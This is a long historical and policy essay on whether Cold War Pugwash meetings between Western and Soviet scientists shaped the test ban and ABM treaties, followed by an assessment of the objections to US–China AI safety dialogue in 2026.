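Watching scientists did not reliably catch spies. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 and noticed nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. He came under suspicion again in 1949 only because American codebreakers had read old Soviet intelligence telegrams.

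No released file seems to describe a Soviet operation that the FBI or MI5 exposed by watching Pugwash scientists. Historians know about intelligence agents in Pugwash largely from a Soviet defector, who identified Pavlichenko, and from the Czech archives, which hold Theodor Němec's file. The FBI may have learned more than it has released, since counter-intelligence services often keep their successes secret. Fear of surveillance may also have stopped some scientists from helping the Soviets. But Kassimeris and Price conclude that even in Britain, where many of MI5's files are open, nobody can know whether the tighter security worked.

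## Whether the meetings changed Soviet or Western policy

The critics' broadest charge was that the meetings weakened Western policy and left Soviet policy unchanged, which could be true even if no spy was ever caught. To refute this, a historian would need to trace a proposal from a meeting to a decision in Moscow, or find a Soviet position that changed after Western scientists had argued against it. To support it, a historian would need to show that the meetings changed a Western government's policy and that the change left the West worse off. A change in policy would not be enough by itself, because a measure such as a test ban could benefit both sides.

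Good evidence of either kind is scarce. Rubinson noted in his *Pugwash literature review* (2019) that the conferences were private and the organisation had a complicated structure. Matthew Evangelista, the political scientist who has made the fullest case that Pugwash influenced Moscow, wrote in a commentary for Kraft and Sachse's volume that many of its chapters are "curiously devoid" of discussion about what Pugwash achieved on war and peace. Enough documents survive on the test ban and missile defence to attempt an assessment of the meetings' influence in those two cases.

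### Wiesner's reports and the Soviet tests of 1961

Jerome Wiesner is the obvious person to examine for evidence that the meetings changed Western policy. He met Soviet scientists at Lac Beauport and Moscow, told Eisenhower that a test ban would be safe, and worked for a ban as Kennedy's science adviser. The Soviet government was also publicly demanding a test ban.

But Wiesner could have reached this opinion without hearing it from a Russian. American physicists were already divided over a test ban, and Evangelista points out that Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior scientists on the wartime bomb project, took opposite sides. Wiesner also would not have accepted a ban on just any terms. In February 1963 he complained to an official of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, in the *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher*, that the United States had no clear position on many of the issues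 that would decide how well a treaty worked. He wanted specific positions on all of them, partly so that nobody would doubt Washington was serious.

The Soviet decision to resume testing in September 1961 is better evidence for the critics. Conservative senators later took it as proof that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow. The decision is stronger evidence that the scientists had little influence, since the conference did not prevent the tests. On 9 September Charles Stelle, the acting American representative at the Geneva talks, said the decision explained why the Soviets had been obstructive there all year. His remarks appear in a chronology published online by ICAAD, an advocacy organisation. If Stelle was right, Moscow had lost interest in a treaty within months of the conference that had encouraged Wiesner.

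A year later Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, denied that he had broken any agreement. He wrote that the three nuclear powers had each decided on their own to stop testing, and that Eisenhower had declared in December 1959 that the United States no longer considered itself bound. France, a NATO ally, had then tested its own bombs. Khrushchev was right that nobody had signed an agreement, but this was no comfort to Americans who had relied on what Soviet colleagues told them.

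Some Western scientists were pressing Moscow to be more open. On 2 December 1961, Linus Pauling wrote to Khrushchev from Moscow and suggested inviting American and British seismologists to work with Soviet scientists in the Soviet Union. Oregon State University has published the letter. The Senate Internal Security Subcommittee had accused Pauling of pro-Soviet bias that March.

### The sealed seismic stations

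Seismology mattered because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant instrument. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government said the inspectors would be spies. At the Pugwash meeting in London from 3 to 7 September 1962, the British geophysicist Edward Bullard and William Penney, who had led the design of the British bomb, suggested a way around this disagreement.

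They proposed sealed automatic stations, which newspapers called "black boxes", to record tremors without staff. An international authority would periodically receive the boxes and analyse the records. According to FAS, three American and three Soviet scientists at the conference then signed a statement outlining a large network of these stations.

Three weeks later, on 28 September, Khrushchev took up the idea in his letter to Kennedy. He still thought each country's own instruments could detect cheating. But if the stations would ease American doubts, he would accept them near the borders of the nuclear powers, with two or three on the territory of each. He was encouraged that very prominent American scientists had approved, and concluded that "the scientists are already in agreement".

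This proposal can be traced from a conference to a head of government more clearly than any other Pugwash proposal of the period. It also shows how a leader could use scientists' names while changing their proposal, because Khrushchev had reduced their large network to two or three stations. Kennedy noticed this, and in his *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* of 8 October he called the British suggestions interesting but said he interpreted them differently. Kennedy's own scientists wanted many more stations and a modest number of inspections.

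The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was no easier to persuade. He told Parliament in November that the scheme would need a very large number of instruments, that they would be difficult to service, and that a government might interfere with them, which experts called "spoofing" (Hansard, 1962). He still promised to study anything that might narrow the gap.

FAS noted that the United States had earlier suggested unmanned stations as a supplement to manned control posts and inspections. Pugwash made the idea easier for Moscow to accept, because Soviet scientists had endorsed it and Khrushchev could credit it to a conference instead of an American negotiator.

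The privacy of the conference caused trouble almost at once. Bertrand Russell mentioned the scheme in a letter to the *New York Times*, and Henry Kissinger disputed his account. The organisers could not publish the discussion to settle what the scientists had proposed. The Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 117635* describes a letter in which Rotblat asked the newspaper to let him set out the facts within the rules on public comment.

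### What the treaty of 1963 owed to the conference

The stations became part of official negotiations that winter. Khrushchev offered three of them and two or three inspections a year. American and Soviet diplomats held ten meetings in January 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Americans wanted ten stations and, as FAS reported, eight to ten inspections.

The Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko complained that Washington had not valued his government's decision to accept inspections in principle. The decision was a real change from the Soviet position of late 1961, but not a new concession. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* pointed out that Moscow had offered three inspections before then.

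The two governments also disagreed about what the Americans had said. Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, claimed that the former head of the American delegation had told him three stations and three inspections would be enough. The American flatly denied this in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The disputed conversation was official, so unofficial scientists were not the only people who could give Moscow a false impression.

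The talks on a complete test ban failed. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where explosions could be detected from outside the testing country. This is the agreement people most often associate with Pugwash, but it did not include black boxes, the best-documented Pugwash proposal of the period. Because the treaty allowed underground tests, it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors.

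The Soviet position moved towards the American one. In September 1962 Khrushchev said he could not accept a test ban limited to the atmosphere, outer space and under water if the United States meant to keep testing underground. He asked for a moratorium on underground tests, suggesting five years. Kennedy refused in October, and less than a year later the Soviet Union signed a treaty without a moratorium.

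The Cuban missile crisis, which broke out two weeks after Kennedy's reply, explains more of this shift than the London conference does. Khrushchev wrote in December that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of testing. According to the National Security Archive, the American government's motives included world opinion, pressure from allies and the fear that more countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Sachse has suggested that the test ban talks might have gone further if Pugwash had met in Moscow in April 1960, as planned, instead of that winter. Nobody can test this, and the talks had many other difficulties.

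Western negotiators also made concessions. They asked for fewer inspections, though better instruments explain much of that reduction. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had said in July 1962, two months before the London conference, that international control posts on Soviet soil might become unnecessary. The final treaty let the United States keep testing underground, so it is hard to argue that Pugwash had persuaded the West to give up something it needed.

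### Missile defence, from Udaipur to Moscow

The case that the meetings influenced Soviet policy is stronger for missile defence. In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow to destroy incoming warheads. American scientists tried to convince their Soviet colleagues that such systems were dangerous, starting at the Pugwash meeting in Udaipur, India, in January 1964.

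They argued that if one country built a defence that covered its cities, the other's cheapest response would be to add warheads until it could overwhelm the defence. Both would have spent a great deal and neither would be safer. They also argued that a defence would make a crisis more dangerous. It could cope better with weakened retaliation from a country that had already been hit than with a full attack, so each side would have a reason to strike first.

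Most Soviet listeners found this idea strange. Evangelista and colleagues note that Soviet participants did not at first accept mutual deterrence, the belief that both sides are safest when each can destroy the other in retaliation. The Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an attack coming. The Russian research organisation PIR Center (2024) sums up the Soviet attitude of the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

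*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani's 2022 case study, tests the account in Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. According to that account, Americans persuaded influential Soviet scientists, who passed the argument to the political leaders, who then agreed to limits. There is good evidence for the first step. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans credited those meetings with the change. They were judging their own powers of persuasion, but they had met him both before and after.

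Soviet leaders took longer to accept the case against missile defence. In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed it on Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet prime minister, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and he rejected it. Scientists had been meeting for three years by then, but Kosygin, the second most powerful man in the Soviet Union, either had not heard the argument or had not believed it.

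The scientists' channel reopened that autumn. Doty (1967) wrote to McNamara on 2 October that the Soviet side had invited a group to Moscow to discuss how new offensive and defensive missiles would affect the strategic balance. The Americans had heard that Kosygin had approved the idea. Their contacts said that official talks probably could not start before the 1968 American election, but that private technical talks could start now. Doty admitted that he could not be sure how closely his contacts were connected to decision-makers. He also asked McNamara whom in the Defense Department the group should keep informed.

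### Three days in the House of Scientists

The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967) contains a detailed American record of the Moscow meeting of 28 to 30 December. The Soviet hosts proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin". Six months after Glassboro, Soviet scientists were treating limits on missile defences as a proper subject for negotiation.

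Doty told them his group's opinions on strategy were close to the administration's, though its members spoke as individuals. He described an arms race in which each side prepared for the worst and overreacted. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had run a defence research institute, spoke of a ratchet that moved only forward. He said Soviet work on missile defence had helped lead to the American decision to build a thin system against China, because American opponents found it hard to argue against the system while Moscow was building its own. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, added that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences.

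Aleksandr Shchukin, a general and deputy chief of the Soviet commission that supervised arms production, disagreed that defences had caused the multiple warheads. But when he thought Wiesner was suggesting that the two countries might abolish offensive missiles and keep defensive ones, he called the idea illusory, because a defensive system might also be used to attack.

Wiesner wanted each side to keep a small deterrent force. He had once thought of one to two hundred rockets, a level at which miscounting the other side's weapons would not matter much. With forces that small, he said, missile defences would be extremely unsettling. They might be useful only if both countries gave up all their offensive weapons and needed protection against a few hidden ones.

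The Americans also changed their position. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Soviet foreign ministry, was pleased to hear them discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, and said they had argued very differently at Udaipur. The Soviets had long wanted to link the two. Wiesner agreed that they belonged together and explained that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess missile defence. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the chairman of the Soviet group, called this a definite advance.

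A critic could cite this as evidence of Soviet influence on American scientists. But Wiesner said that the American government was already willing to discuss both kinds of weapon officially, and the negotiations that followed covered both. Linking the two also suited the United States, which was worried about the growing Soviet missile force.

The scientists could not keep the Vietnam War out of their discussions. The physicist Petr Kapitsa called it a great gulf between the two sides, and Millionshchikov said he could not imagine an arms agreement while the war risked a military confrontation. Doty had said at the outset that the group could do very little about Vietnam from Moscow, and he told Kapitsa that the Americans would answer when the agenda reached the war.

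### Cost, technology and high politics

The two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. By the time they signed it, Soviet officials had adopted the American reasoning, in public and in private, and Soviet negotiators had proposed extensive limits themselves. *Arms Control Physics*, an article in Physics Today, says that Soviet scientists' change of mind contributed to the treaty.

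The evidence is weakest for the link between the scientists and the leaders. Soviet Pugwash members had the connections to reach Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Kosygin, but Rani found very little evidence that they used them to argue against missile defence. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. Evangelista also suggests that a KGB agent in the Soviet delegation could have reported the discussions directly to the top leaders.

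The Soviet leaders had other reasons to agree. Their anti-missile system did not work well. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes White House official Spurgeon Keeny, who wrote in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm it. The designers had planned for an attack by only six or seven missiles. A larger system would also have been very expensive. PIR Center quotes an American estimate of at least 15 to 20 billion dollars for a major one.

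If Soviet engineers had told Brezhnev that missile defence was hopeless, he gave up little by signing the ABM Treaty, especially since it let him keep the system around Moscow. Rani thinks it is about as likely that Soviet leaders still had some faith in the technology, as Evangelista believes. In that case they needed a strategic reason to give it up, and the scientists had supplied one. But American officials made the same argument at Glassboro and in later talks, so the leaders could have learned it without Pugwash.

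High-level politics decided the timing of the talks. According to the Office of the Historian, Moscow delayed them over Vietnam and the Middle East, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 set them back again. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an agreement with Washington, and President Nixon wanted one before the 1972 election. Kissinger, in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, credits his private channel to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He had an obvious interest in that version, as the scientists had in theirs. He had also sat with Doty and Wiesner in Moscow in 1967, although *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) reports that he did not at first want sharp limits on missile defence.

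These explanations are compatible. The leaders could accept limits because the system was costly and ineffective, and they had a reason to negotiate because they wanted an agreement. The scientists probably helped Soviet officials understand why the Americans thought defence was dangerous, which would have made the American proposals look less like a trick. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that there would have been no treaty without Pugwash. One reader of Rani's study similarly objected that the leaders may already have been more likely than not to accept limits.

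The case still counts heavily against the charge that influence ran only one way, because the idea began in the United States and Soviet scientists resisted it before accepting it. The treaty bound both sides equally, and Washington had no plan to defend the country against a full Soviet attack. A critic might still argue that the treaty left the West worse off because the Soviet stockpile of warheads grew rapidly after 1972, but that growth was a reason to want better limits on offensive missiles, which the scientists had also called for.

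### Whether conference statements moved Western opinion

Soviet officials hoped, and critics feared, that eminent names would sway the Western public. That could happen only if people had heard of Pugwash. In September 1972, four months after the signing of the missile treaty, a member of the House of Lords asked where or what "Pugwash" was. The minister who replied thought it was a conference held every two or three years and said he had been trying to find out how it got its name. Few people outside the field knew of Pugwash when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

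The public did fear fallout, and Evangelista argues that public outcry, rather than any scientific consensus, pushed governments to act on it. But the fear began with the American test of 1954, before Pugwash existed. Scientists outside the conferences spread the warnings, and some who attended, such as Pauling, reached much larger audiences on their own than the conferences did. Thousands of scientists supported the Vienna Declaration of 1958, but most of them presumably agreed with it already. Later statements, such as the one from Karlovy Vary against NATO's planned nuclear fleet, annoyed officials but had less effect on voters.

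The sealed stations had a more visible effect on Western politics. In November 1962 the Labour MP Christopher Mayhew asked Macmillan whether the stations could overcome Soviet objections without weakening Western safeguards. Hansard's *Nuclear Tests* records that another MP, Arthur Henderson, later suggested nine or ten stations in return for fewer inspections. Both MPs were using a proposal from a meeting with Soviet scientists to press their own government towards the Soviet position on inspections.

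Both men were proposing a compromise, and Henderson wanted about three times as many stations as Moscow had offered. Macmillan replied that the Western position already reflected the advice of British and American scientists, and he did not give way. If this was an effect of Soviet propaganda, it was limited to a few awkward questions in Parliament.

### The nuclear winter allegation

The most ambitious claim about Soviet influence on Western science came from Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in New York in 2000. He told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had promoted the theory of nuclear winter to turn Western opinion against the new American missiles that NATO planned to station in Europe. According to the theory, smoke and dust from a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the earth enough to ruin harvests far from the fighting.

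Western scientists published the theory of nuclear winter first. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist, and John Birks, an American, calculated how much smoke would enter the atmosphere from forests and cities burning in a nuclear war. The following year a group of Americans that included the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the resulting cooling. They published their assumptions, and some scientists who repeated the work disagreed. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported a much milder effect. Because Western critics could redo the calculations, a false Soviet report could not have controlled the results.

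Soviet scientists did take up the subject. In the spring of 1983, after President Reagan announced his plan for a new missile defence, members of the Soviet Academy set up a Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. According to Physics Today, its chairman, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, visited the United States with Vladimir Aleksandrov, a climate modeller at the Academy's Computing Center. The Soviet government had good reason to publicise results that made using American nuclear weapons look suicidal, and the KGB may well have helped, which would support a modest version of Tretyakov's claim. But no KGB document confirming even this seems to have surfaced, and the American missiles still began to arrive in Europe in November 1983.

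In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet military analyst Vitalii Tsygichko says that Soviet military analysts were discussing such an effect, under another name, years before American scientists did. If so, the Soviet military had considered the danger for its own planning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a hoax. Tsygichko's recollection could also explain how a KGB officer came to believe that the theory was Soviet.

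The nuclear winter theory may have had more effect in Moscow than in Washington. Evangelista once called the attention to nuclear winter a "fleeting episode" because it did little for arms control. In his commentary he accepts a correction from the historian Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who found that contact with American climate modellers gave standing to an entire field of Soviet research. Nikita Moiseev, who led the work at the Computing Center, used the results to promote ideas about governing the global environment that did not depend on Marxism-Leninism or party control.

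History News Network's *Classified Soviet documents published in English at National Security Archive website* describes how Velikhov and American scientists broke through Soviet military secrecy in the last years of the Cold War. In 1986 Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, much as Pauling had urged Khrushchev to do 25 years earlier. By then Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and wanted this kind of openness, so Velikhov's success owed a great deal to the change of leader.

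### How one meeting could do both

In 1960 the Soviet government planned a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev formally asked the Continuing Committee to send delegates. Some members were inclined to agree. Rotblat opposed it because he thought an obvious propaganda exercise would discredit Pugwash in the West, and he won. Afterwards, he recalled, Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly. Rotblat told this story some forty years later to argue that Soviet attempts to exploit Pugwash had failed, which is too generous given the press campaign of 1957. But the story fits Topchiev's position. He had to ask for the propaganda because his superiors wanted it, but he could carry messages to them only as long as Western scientists thought the meetings worth attending.

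Evangelista found that in the early years the Soviet foreign ministry much preferred openly pro-communist organisations to Pugwash, until Khrushchev, persuaded by Leo Szilard, overruled it. The ministry's preference made sense if propaganda was the only aim, because the World Peace Council was far more obedient. Khrushchev evidently wanted something an obedient organisation could not give him. Olšáková thinks Moscow came to prefer Pugwash for promoting its peace proposals, but even for that it needed Western scientists who were free to disagree.

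In his letter about the seismic stations, Khrushchev used the American scientists' approval to put pressure on Kennedy, but he also offered to allow foreign-monitored equipment on Soviet soil. Senior officers and a KGB colonel sat at the back of the room in Moscow in December 1967, partly to keep watch on the Soviet scientists. They also heard Americans explain over three days why missile defence would make both countries less safe.

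## Objections to US–China AI talks today and the replies

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on artificial intelligence in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks led to an agreement later that year on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. The two governments then went two years without formally discussing the risks of AI.

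President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" and that he expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. China's commerce ministry counts a session in the United States that September as the first. It took place during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

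On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country alert the other to AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and hold another round of talks in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

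Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official dialogue has therefore produced some principles and a plan for a channel, but no announced limit on what either country may build.

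Specialists from China and the West also meet in about a dozen unofficial dialogues. The best known for scientists is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a Western group called the Safe AI Forum hosted its second meeting in Beijing in March 2024 (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024)). Others are Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks among policy experts. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, convenes some of them.

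### Senator Sanders's panel

The loudest American dispute over contact with Chinese AI specialists was about a public panel on the danger that AI poses to humanity. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held the panel at the Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026, and it lasted about 75 minutes. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) lists four speakers. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, appeared with two Chinese academics who joined online: Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

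Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* contains a transcript in which Zeng said nobody had scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and supported stopping work on it. Xue called international efforts to control AI fragmented and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. He disputed that the United States and China were in an AI race and proposed that their scientists develop safety standards and protocols together. He also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

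Bessent replied on social media that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The *Washington Post* ran an editorial headlined "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". Sanders had answered Bessent and another critic, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, before the panel began. He said in Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could do the same.

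Within three weeks Bessent was describing the new official AI talks as one of the main achievements of the Beijing summit. A government can want to talk to Beijing itself and object to a senator doing so without contradiction, because an official negotiator answers to the president and can keep a common position. But Bessent's later role makes it hard to argue that discussing AI safety with Chinese counterparts is dangerous in itself.

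Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more careful objection in Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash* (2026). He respected Sanders's concerns and thought Americans should discuss child safety, the effects on communities and lost jobs, but said they should not "partner with foreign adversaries" on them. His argument is strong for those subjects, which Congress can deal with alone, but weaker for the panel's main subject, because an American law would not prevent an accident with a Chinese model.

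### Diplomats where engineers are needed

Just before the May summit, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, set out the moderate case against expecting much from official talks. Its *AI Dialogue with China* argues that Beijing sent foreign ministry staff without technical training to the earlier talks, instead of engineers and scientists, so the two sides could not discuss much of substance.

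Supporters of dialogue do not dispute this. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He concludes that the two governments had expected different conversations.

He replies to the critics that China has changed since then. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, said its results were similar to Anthropic's. This shows that China has people who could hold a technical conversation, though Beijing may not send them.

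R Street made the same criticism of Washington. It argued that the Treasury is suited to discussing tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". The September session gave this warning some support, since the two governments included AI in trade consultations that also covered tariff cuts and a new investment council. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods will need different people. Singer suggests that the American government work closely with the leading AI companies while remembering that they have their own interests.

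The objection does not apply to most unofficial dialogues, which exist largely to bring specialists together. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, called the 2024 Beijing meeting an "extraordinary opportunity" to gather Chinese and Western experts on the safety of very advanced systems. Such experts can compare what they know but cannot commit a government to anything, so they do not replace the engineers missing from the official talks.

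### Chips in return for safety

A second suspicion is that Beijing talks about safety to get relief from American controls on advanced chips. Singer's account of the Geneva talks supports this suspicion. He argues that Washington should reject any deal that exchanges chips for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024.

American critics worry about concessions on chip controls because they think the controls work. In the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), two Republican committee chairmen said that the controls on chips and chip-making equipment had strengthened the American advantage. They spoke after a classified briefing by the CIA and other agencies. If they are right, a concession on chips would give up a measurable advantage in exchange for promises whose value would be hard to judge.

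So far the two governments have kept the subjects separate. According to Stanciuc, the September talks in Manhattan did not cover chip controls. But using a trade forum makes a later bargain easier to arrange, because the same negotiators handle both tariffs and AI.

Some Chinese specialists connect safety with American restrictions. According to a summary in *AI Safety in China*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on testing methods and incident reports. But she warned against using AI security as a general reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services, scientific exchange or the movement of talent, and said China would not accept risk assessments defined by the United States alone. An American negotiator could reasonably hear this as a condition. However, Cai stated it openly, and it concerns the terms of cooperation more than the sale of chips.

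An unofficial meeting cannot lift an export control. It could at most persuade American participants to argue for lifting one. Singer convenes such meetings and still opposes the trade.

### Commitments that nobody can verify

R Street's main argument is that talks may lead to treaties that hurt the countries that obey them. It gives two examples. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleship tonnage. By the time Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limits, the others had spent years planning their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

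R Street argues that AI would be harder to police than either. Inspectors could measure a navy's tonnage, but a model's parameter count (the number of values adjusted during training) is a poor guide to what the model can do. Outsiders could not tell a laboratory that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it. R Street therefore advises Washington to hold talks but not to sign any agreement.

The biological example is less damaging to the case for talks than it looks. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in 1969, three years before the convention, because he thought the country did not need them. The treaty therefore did not cause the United States to give up its programme. It did do serious harm by creating a false impression that the Soviet Union had given up its own.

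The objection is to binding limits, and R Street supports most of what the two governments have done. It praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and recommends crisis channels, voluntary norms and efforts to agree about military AI. The alert channel and the Shenzhen statement on military decisions both fit that advice. Neither can be verified, and either country could conceal an incident, but a country that received no alert would be worse off than it is now only if it had come to rely on the channel.

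R Street also fears that dialogue will drift towards enforceable limits, and it has a point, because many participants openly want limits. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 called for international "red lines". Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, wants the two governments to expand their agreement on nuclear weapons into detailed rules and red lines that both can accept, though he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. In the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and define dangerous behaviour by AI.

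Singer replies by proposing to start with the tests. He compares them to crash tests for cars, but says AI tests are new, difficult and mostly unstandardised, and that models keep changing after release. The two countries could compare how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. This would require no trust, since each side could try the other's method on its own models. It might also make a later promise easier to check. A government that rejects every limit in advance has less reason to want such tests, but could still use them to find faults in American models.

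### Whether talking slows the United States

The harsher critics think that any talk of shared danger helps China catch up. Joe Grogan, a domestic policy adviser in Trump's first term, argued this in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* (2026). He wrote that the Chinese guests' presence legitimised China's approach to AI, and he called opposition to data centres surrender. He argued that China would start to write the rules if America slowed down.

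Most of Grogan's column is about a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March to halt new data centres until Congress passed a wider set of rules. The halt would slow American companies, and Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called it "idiocy". But the bill came a month before the panel and did not depend on anything Xue or Zeng said, so a senator could support the dialogue and vote against the bill.

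Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, based his objection on reciprocity. China had just blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up, for $2 billion, and according to Harrigan it had stopped the founders from leaving the country during its review. He said Sanders now wanted to give China "a seat at the table". The Manus case shows how tightly Beijing guards its AI industry, but it is not a reason for Americans to avoid hearing from Chinese researchers such as Xue and Zeng, who were panelists and had no vote on American policy.

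The critics could have made more of Zeng's call to stop superintelligence, because a Chinese scientist can recommend in Washington a restraint that his own government has not adopted. If American companies followed that advice and Chinese companies did not, the United States would lose its lead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that China's leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but put innovation and economic growth first. It thought they supported CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety association, probably mainly because they wanted to join global discussions.

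This does not make the recommendation insincere or Chinese in origin. Zeng's argument applied to developers everywhere, and he said Tegmark and Xue had joined him in a statement on superintelligence. Some Americans already worried about the technology without Zeng's persuasion. Xue's statement that there is no national race is easier to discount, since it suits a country whose best models are some months behind. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, gives a better reason to question the race, which she says weakens each side's incentive to be careful and makes each more suspicious of the other. She also warns that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

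The official talks are the best test of the objection so far, and they have not slowed AI development. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules on AI while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A later president might be easier to persuade, but for now supporters of dialogue have more reason to complain than its opponents. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for Carnegie, accused the two governments and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" at one of the summits.

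### The Chinese participants' ties to the state

The objection closest to the Senate staff's 1961 case is that Chinese participants answer to the Communist Party. Xue and Zeng do have official links. China's Ministry of Science and Technology backs the committee that Xue chairs. Zeng is connected to the same committee and told *Time* magazine in 2025 that he was "highly involved in policymaking". In a June letter published by his office, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, called the two panelists "Chinese government affiliates" and described Tsinghua as central to China's policy of joining military and civilian research.

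Cotton's word is fairer than that of Grogan, who called the same men "top Chinese AI officials". Both men hold academic posts and also advise the state. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, in the conservative *Daily Wire*, went further, under a line that described China as "desperate to use the left". The defence laboratories at Tsinghua are a good reason to be careful about joint research with the university, but they have little bearing on a livestreamed discussion with a professor of science policy.

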